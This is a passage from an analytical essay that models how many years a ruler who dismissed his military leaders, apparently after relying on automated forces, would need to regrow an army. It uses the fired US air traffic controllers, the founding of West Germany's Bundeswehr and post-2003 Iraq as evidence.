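T = F + D × log2(L / P(t))

D is the time experienced leaders need to double their number, and log2 counts the doublings. A force that has 250 leaders and needs 1,000 has to double its leaders twice.

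As an illustration, assume P0 is 2,000, L is 1,000 and D is three years. An infantry battalion of about 600 soldiers needs perhaps 25 such leaders, counting the senior sergeants of its platoons. So 1,000 leaders could run about 40 battalions, or 24,000 soldiers, leaving none for headquarters and schools. The table gives the years of regrowth needed on top of the refresher course. In the last column, the ruler permanently keeps 500 of the 2,000 leaders in service as a cadre and dismisses the other 1,500.

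| Years since dismissal | Leaders left, λ = 0.2 | Regrowth, λ = 0.2 | Leaders left, λ = 0.08 | Regrowth, λ = 0.08 | Regrowth with a cadre of 500, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 736 | 1.3 years | 1,341 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 271 | 5.7 years | 899 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 15 | 100 | 10.0 years | 602 | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 37 | 14.3 years | 404 | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |

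Recall alone is enough for the first 3.5 years at the higher rate of loss and the first 8.7 years at the lower one. After that, each further year of waiting lengthens the rebuilding by a fixed amount, D divided by the time the pool takes to halve. In the illustration, this is about ten months at the higher rate and four months at the lower. If the pool halved in less than three years, each year of waiting would add more than a year to the rebuilding.

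With the cadre of 500 leaders, regrowth would take at most three years, because their number needs to double only once. But the cadre has to keep recruiting to stay that size. *Evaluating the Army's Ability to Regenerate* (Nataraj, Markel and colleagues, 2017) models how the US Army could expand, using past records showing that about 95% of enlisted soldiers with 15 years' service stay for another year. At that rate, a cadre that recruited nobody would shrink from 500 to about 300 in ten years, and the maximum regrowth time would rise from three years to more than five.

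### How fast the pool shrinks

The American air traffic controllers provide the best evidence about λ, because the GAO surveyed them in 1986 and two unions also gave figures for how many wanted their jobs back. In 1993, 12 years after the dismissals, the union then representing controllers estimated that more than 3,000 of the 11,400 dismissed wanted to return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *End to Ban on Air Controllers Is Urged*. The head of a successor to the strikers' old union later said more than 5,000 had applied, according to AVweb's *…PATCO Says “I Told You So”*.

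West Germany's screening of its former soldiers and officers nearly 12 years after the war gives a rough check. The table shows the value of λ that would produce the share available in each case.

| Group | Share available | Years away | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers who answered the GAO and wanted to return | 94% | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| The same, counting everyone the GAO could not reach as lost | 56% | 4.9 | 0.12 |
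| Controllers who wanted to return, by the newer union's estimate | 26% | 12 | 0.11 |
| Controllers who applied, by the older union's count | 44% | 12 | 0.07 |
| German soldiers who applied and were fit | 33% | 11.6 | 0.09 |
| German officers who applied and passed screening | 51% | 11.6 | 0.06 |

The higher count of controllers is probably more accurate, since Aviation Week's *Fired Controllers Still Press to Regain Their Jobs* also reported nearly 5,000 seeking reinstatement. The German figures leave out veterans who never applied, which biases λ downward, but they also include men the war had already disabled, which biases it upward. Still, most of the values lie between 0.06 and 0.12, so 0.08 is a reasonable guess for people who left a country without internal conflict.

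Some former staff who want to return may not be eligible for rehire. The FAA hired only 846 of the applicants, by the same union leader's count. The union said the agency had turned away thousands because of their age, and it sued, according to AINonline's *Patco Is Alive if Not So Well* (2007). The number is low partly because the FAA had few vacancies when it began rehiring. But an employer with strict age limits would still find a smaller pool than the union did.

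None of these cases supports a λ of 0.2, which represents worse conditions, like those in Iraq after 2003, where former officers emigrated, died in the fighting or joined the other side. But Iraq's pool of former officers also shrank because the army recalled some of them, and those officers had not been lost. If the true λ were 0.08, 1,452 of 2,000 leaders would be available after four years. If the army then recalled 1,000 of them, 452 would remain at home, and counting only those would wrongly give a λ of 0.37.

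A constant rate also describes ageing poorly. If dismissed leaders are spread evenly between the ages of 35 and 50, and nobody over 55 can return, ageing rules out no one for the first five years and everyone by year 20. With λ at 0.08, the formula still gives 404 people who could return then. It therefore somewhat underestimates the number available in the early years and greatly overestimates it in the later ones.

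The formula also assumes that everyone is dismissed on the same day. If a ruler instead let his force shrink through retirement, the loss would start slowly, at about 5% of senior sergeants a year based on the American figures, and speed up as the last recruits aged.

### Refusal

Unwillingness to return does not grow steadily with time either. When Turkey ordered former pilots back to the air force in 2017, about 40 of some 300 complied. If only that share of the 2,000 leaders in the illustration were willing to return, the ruler would have 267 on the first day. He would need 5.7 years of regrowth, the same as after ten years of loss at a λ of 0.2. A refusal on this scale is better treated as a cut in P0 than as a high λ.

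How many people return depends heavily on the terms offered. In the GAO's survey, 95% of dismissed controllers said they would have returned at their old grade, but only 23% would have done so with no say in where they worked, which would imply a λ of 0.3. A government could therefore have lost about three-quarters of them within five years of their dismissal just by insisting on choosing their posts.

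Money also helps. Nataraj and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that a bonus of about $8,200 would raise re-enlistment among eligible soldiers by 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points. This effect is modest and applies to people still in uniform. Former soldiers with good civilian jobs would probably want a larger bonus, while those put out of work by machines might accept a smaller one.

Some veterans willing to return would be unacceptable to the ruler, but he may have little choice but to take them. West Germany had no other source of experienced professionals, according to DW's account of the Bundeswehr's origins. DW also quotes the historian Sönke Neitzel's judgement that the Wehrmacht generation served the new republic loyally. Iraq's recalled officers had much worse relations with their government. A ruler who had dismissed his officers because he feared a coup would have good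 reason to expect an outcome like Iraq's.

### How many leaders the force starts with

The ratio of P0 to L matters as much as λ. The illustration assumes two former leaders for every post. This roughly matches Iraq, whose new Defence Ministry had about half as many people in 2008 as the old one, though the ratio for officers may have been different.

West Germany had a much larger surplus. Time's *The Next Wehrmacht* reports that West German planners wanted 35 to 40 generals, and that the Wehrmacht had had 1,400 in 1945. With 35 former generals for each post, recall alone could fill the posts for almost 18 years even if λ were 0.2, though in practice age would rule out recall sooner.

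A bigger pool has diminishing value, though. Doubling P0 adds only one halving time (3.5 years at the higher rate of loss) to the period in which recall is enough. A ruler gains the same time by halving the force he means to rebuild.

### How fast leaders can double their number

D is harder to estimate than λ. The FAA's recovery in the first four years after the strike implies a doubling time of three to six years, depending on which audit's starting figure is right. The agency had a working academy and plenty of applicants.

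The German army grew faster in the 1930s. Its total number of officers doubled about every year and a half between 1933 and 1939, but that count includes reservists and many new lieutenants. The number of career captains doubled in a little under four years between 1933 and 1937, and some of them were veterans or policemen with years of experience.

Three years is therefore optimistic for mid-grade leaders, though it might be possible if the force still had captains and junior sergeants ready for promotion. A ruler who had dismissed everyone ten years earlier would have hardly any, and an American army officer legally needs at least six and a half years to reach major. The table shows how much D matters after ten years, with the other inputs unchanged.

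| Doubling time (D) | Regrowth at t = 10, λ = 0.2 | Regrowth at t = 10, λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 0.2 years |
| 3 years | 5.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 years | 11.3 years | 0.9 years |

After ten years at the lower rate of loss, 899 of the 1,000 leaders are still available, so the doubling time hardly matters, but at the higher rate it matters more than anything else. AI tutors that still worked might shorten the doubling time (D), and the 1.5-year row gives an idea of how much that would help.

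### Refresher courses and recruits

The formula also treats F as fixed, though it probably grows. Experienced controllers needed about six months or less to requalify in the early 1980s, but a year or more by the mid-1990s.

A refresher course may also restore less than it seems to. When Wisher and colleagues tested former combat engineers before and after five days of training, their average score rose from 62% to 74% on the tasks they had practised but stayed at 48% on subjects the course left out. A short course for a former battalion commander would have the same weakness, since nobody can practise every part of the job in a few weeks. Six months is a fair assumption for people who left within the last five years, but optimistic for those who left 15 years ago.

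Returning officers also need soldiers. After a long gap, most of the privates would have to be new recruits, who can train at the same time as the officers but may take longer. On Nataraj and colleagues' timetable, even an intact army gains little strength before the third year, so a ruler with enough former majors could still have to wait for battalions.

Finding recruits might be easier for him than for most governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, when many people were out of work, the US Army added about 47,000 soldiers in three years instead of the planned six. In 2006, when unemployment was 4.6%, it met its recruiting target only by spending much more and lowering its standards. If machines had taken most civilian jobs as well, an army offering steady pay would probably have many applicants.

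Some of the delay comes before training starts. West Germany opened its planning office in October 1950, five years before it had any soldiers, according to the Bundeswehr, though diplomacy took up most of that time. Germany's present expansion is slow for more ordinary reasons. In 2025 the Bundeswehr took an average of 112 days to hire an applicant, and about 20% of recruits dropped out, according to *Germany* (Hallam, 2026), a report on the parliamentary commissioner's annual review. A frightened ruler could skip many of the hiring procedures, but he would still lose some recruits.

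### Lost addresses and lost routines

P(t) includes people who could serve even if the ruler doesn't know where they live. The GAO had difficulty tracing dismissed controllers in 1986, mostly because of poor records. The FAA's computer file had no addresses for 3,634 of the 11,019 dismissed controllers, and the other addresses were nearly five years old. The auditors got new or better addresses for about 205 people in a sample of 800 by borrowing a membership list from a group of former strikers and leaving a message on the group's telephone hotline.

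Germany is now trying to close a similar gap. It counts all of its roughly 860,000 military veterans as theoretical reservists, but only about 60,000 were on call in 2025, Hallam reports. Patrick Sensburg, head of the reservists' association, told the Financial Times that the army stopped tracking former conscripts when it suspended conscription in 2011. He also blamed privacy law. "We have lost their contacts," he said, according to *Data protection rules hinder German army expansion*, a thread on a Canadian army forum. In July 2026 the army began writing to former soldiers because many of its records were out of date or incomplete, according to the Bundeswehr's *Bestand der Reserve* (2026).

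This loss can undo most of the benefit of a large pool. Suppose the ruler in the illustration can find only 1,200 of his 2,000 former leaders, or 60%, the share the GAO managed to reach. Recall alone is then enough for 11 months instead of three and a half years at the higher rate of loss, and for 2.3 years instead of 8.7 at the lower rate. Keeping an up-to-date list would recover that lost time and costs very little compared with keeping a cadre.

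Other kinds of institutional memory are harder to fit into the formula, which equates 1,000 capable leaders with a capable force. Iraq had recalled thousands of officers by 2008 and still had a ministry that struggled to write contracts. A force also needs people who know which units work well together, which suppliers deliver and which informants tell the truth. No case gives a figure for how long this knowledge takes to rebuild once everyone who had it has gone. Rebuilding it would lengthen T, so the results in the tables are closer to minimum times than to forecasts.

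### Crude enforcement and foreign recruits

A ruler may not need a good army, because guarding a palace, closing roads or breaking up a demonstration takes fewer experienced leaders than moving a division across the country. If 250 leaders were enough, the ruler could rely on recall alone for 10.4 years at the higher rate of loss, instead of 3.5. At the lower rate, recall would be enough until the former leaders were too old to serve. After 20 years at the higher rate, the ruler would need 8.3 years of regrowth instead of 14.3.

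Iraq's militias raised tens of thousands of men within weeks in 2014, which suggests that even 8.3 years may be too long for this kind of work. But the militias already had commanders, and many of their volunteers believed in the cause. A ruler who depended on machines because few people supported him would have more trouble finding such volunteers.

Whether a crude force is enough also depends on its opponents. If nobody else in the country has trained fighters, a few thousand armed men may be able to hold the capital. But some of the dismissed leaders might join the other side, as some Iraqi officers joined the insurgency. The new army could no longer recruit those officers, and it needed more leaders to fight them. In the formula, such a defection lowers P(t) and raises L.

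Foreign recruits would help most after a long gap. After 20 years of losses at the higher rate, the ruler would have 37 experienced leaders left. If he could hire 200 more abroad, he would have 237, and regrowth would take 6.2 years instead of 14.3. After a gap of five years, the same 200 recruits would shorten regrowth by only about one year.

A market for dismissed specialists can form quickly. By June 1982, less than a year after the strike, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Australia, Switzerland and other countries had hired 250 to 300 of the American controllers, and more than 1,000 had applied for jobs abroad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* (1982). Directing aircraft is much the same job everywhere, and controllers use English. But a foreign major might not speak his soldiers' language, and they might resent him. A foreign policeman would know none of the local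 families. Foreigners would probably be more useful as instructors and staff officers, as the Americans were in Iraq and West Germany, than as patrol commanders.

The number of foreign majors available would depend on whether other countries had also automated their armies. If most had done so at about the same time, foreign majors would be getting fewer and older too. Governments could also stop them from going, as the United States did when Pakistan was ready to train Turkish pilots.

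### How long a ruler could wait

The rebuilding time matters only relative to how long the ruling group could survive without a working force, which has varied widely. Bashar al-Assad lost Syria less than two weeks after rebels attacked his army in late November 2024. West Germany survived ten years without an army because Allied troops protected it, and it still had police. A ruler whose machines had failed completely and who had no police or foreign protector would be much closer to Assad's position.

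Rearranging the formula gives the latest moment at which a ruler could still rebuild in time. The table is for a six-month refresher course and no cadre, with the other inputs the same as in the first illustration.

| How long the ruler could survive without a force | Latest recovery point, λ = 0.2 | Latest recovery point, λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Never | Never |
| Six months | 3.5 years after dismissal | 8.7 years |
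| Two years | 5.2 years | 13.0 years |
| Five years | 8.7 years | 21.7 years |

The last figure is too high, because almost nobody dismissed that long ago would be young enough to return. The others rest on guesses about D and L that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The top row doesn't depend on either guess, because a ruler who can last only three months cannot use former officers who need six months to get ready, however many there are and however recently he dismissed them.

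He could accept officers who had not finished their refresher courses, and probably would for crude enforcement. A partial failure would also give him more time. If half of his machines still obeyed and he could tell which ones, they might hold the main cities while he trained people to take over.

A cadre is more useful in a sudden crisis than the three-year cap suggests, because its members need no refresher course. Under these assumptions, 500 leaders could start organising about 20 battalions on the first day, or use their own units to guard the ministries and airports before older officers had all answered their letters.
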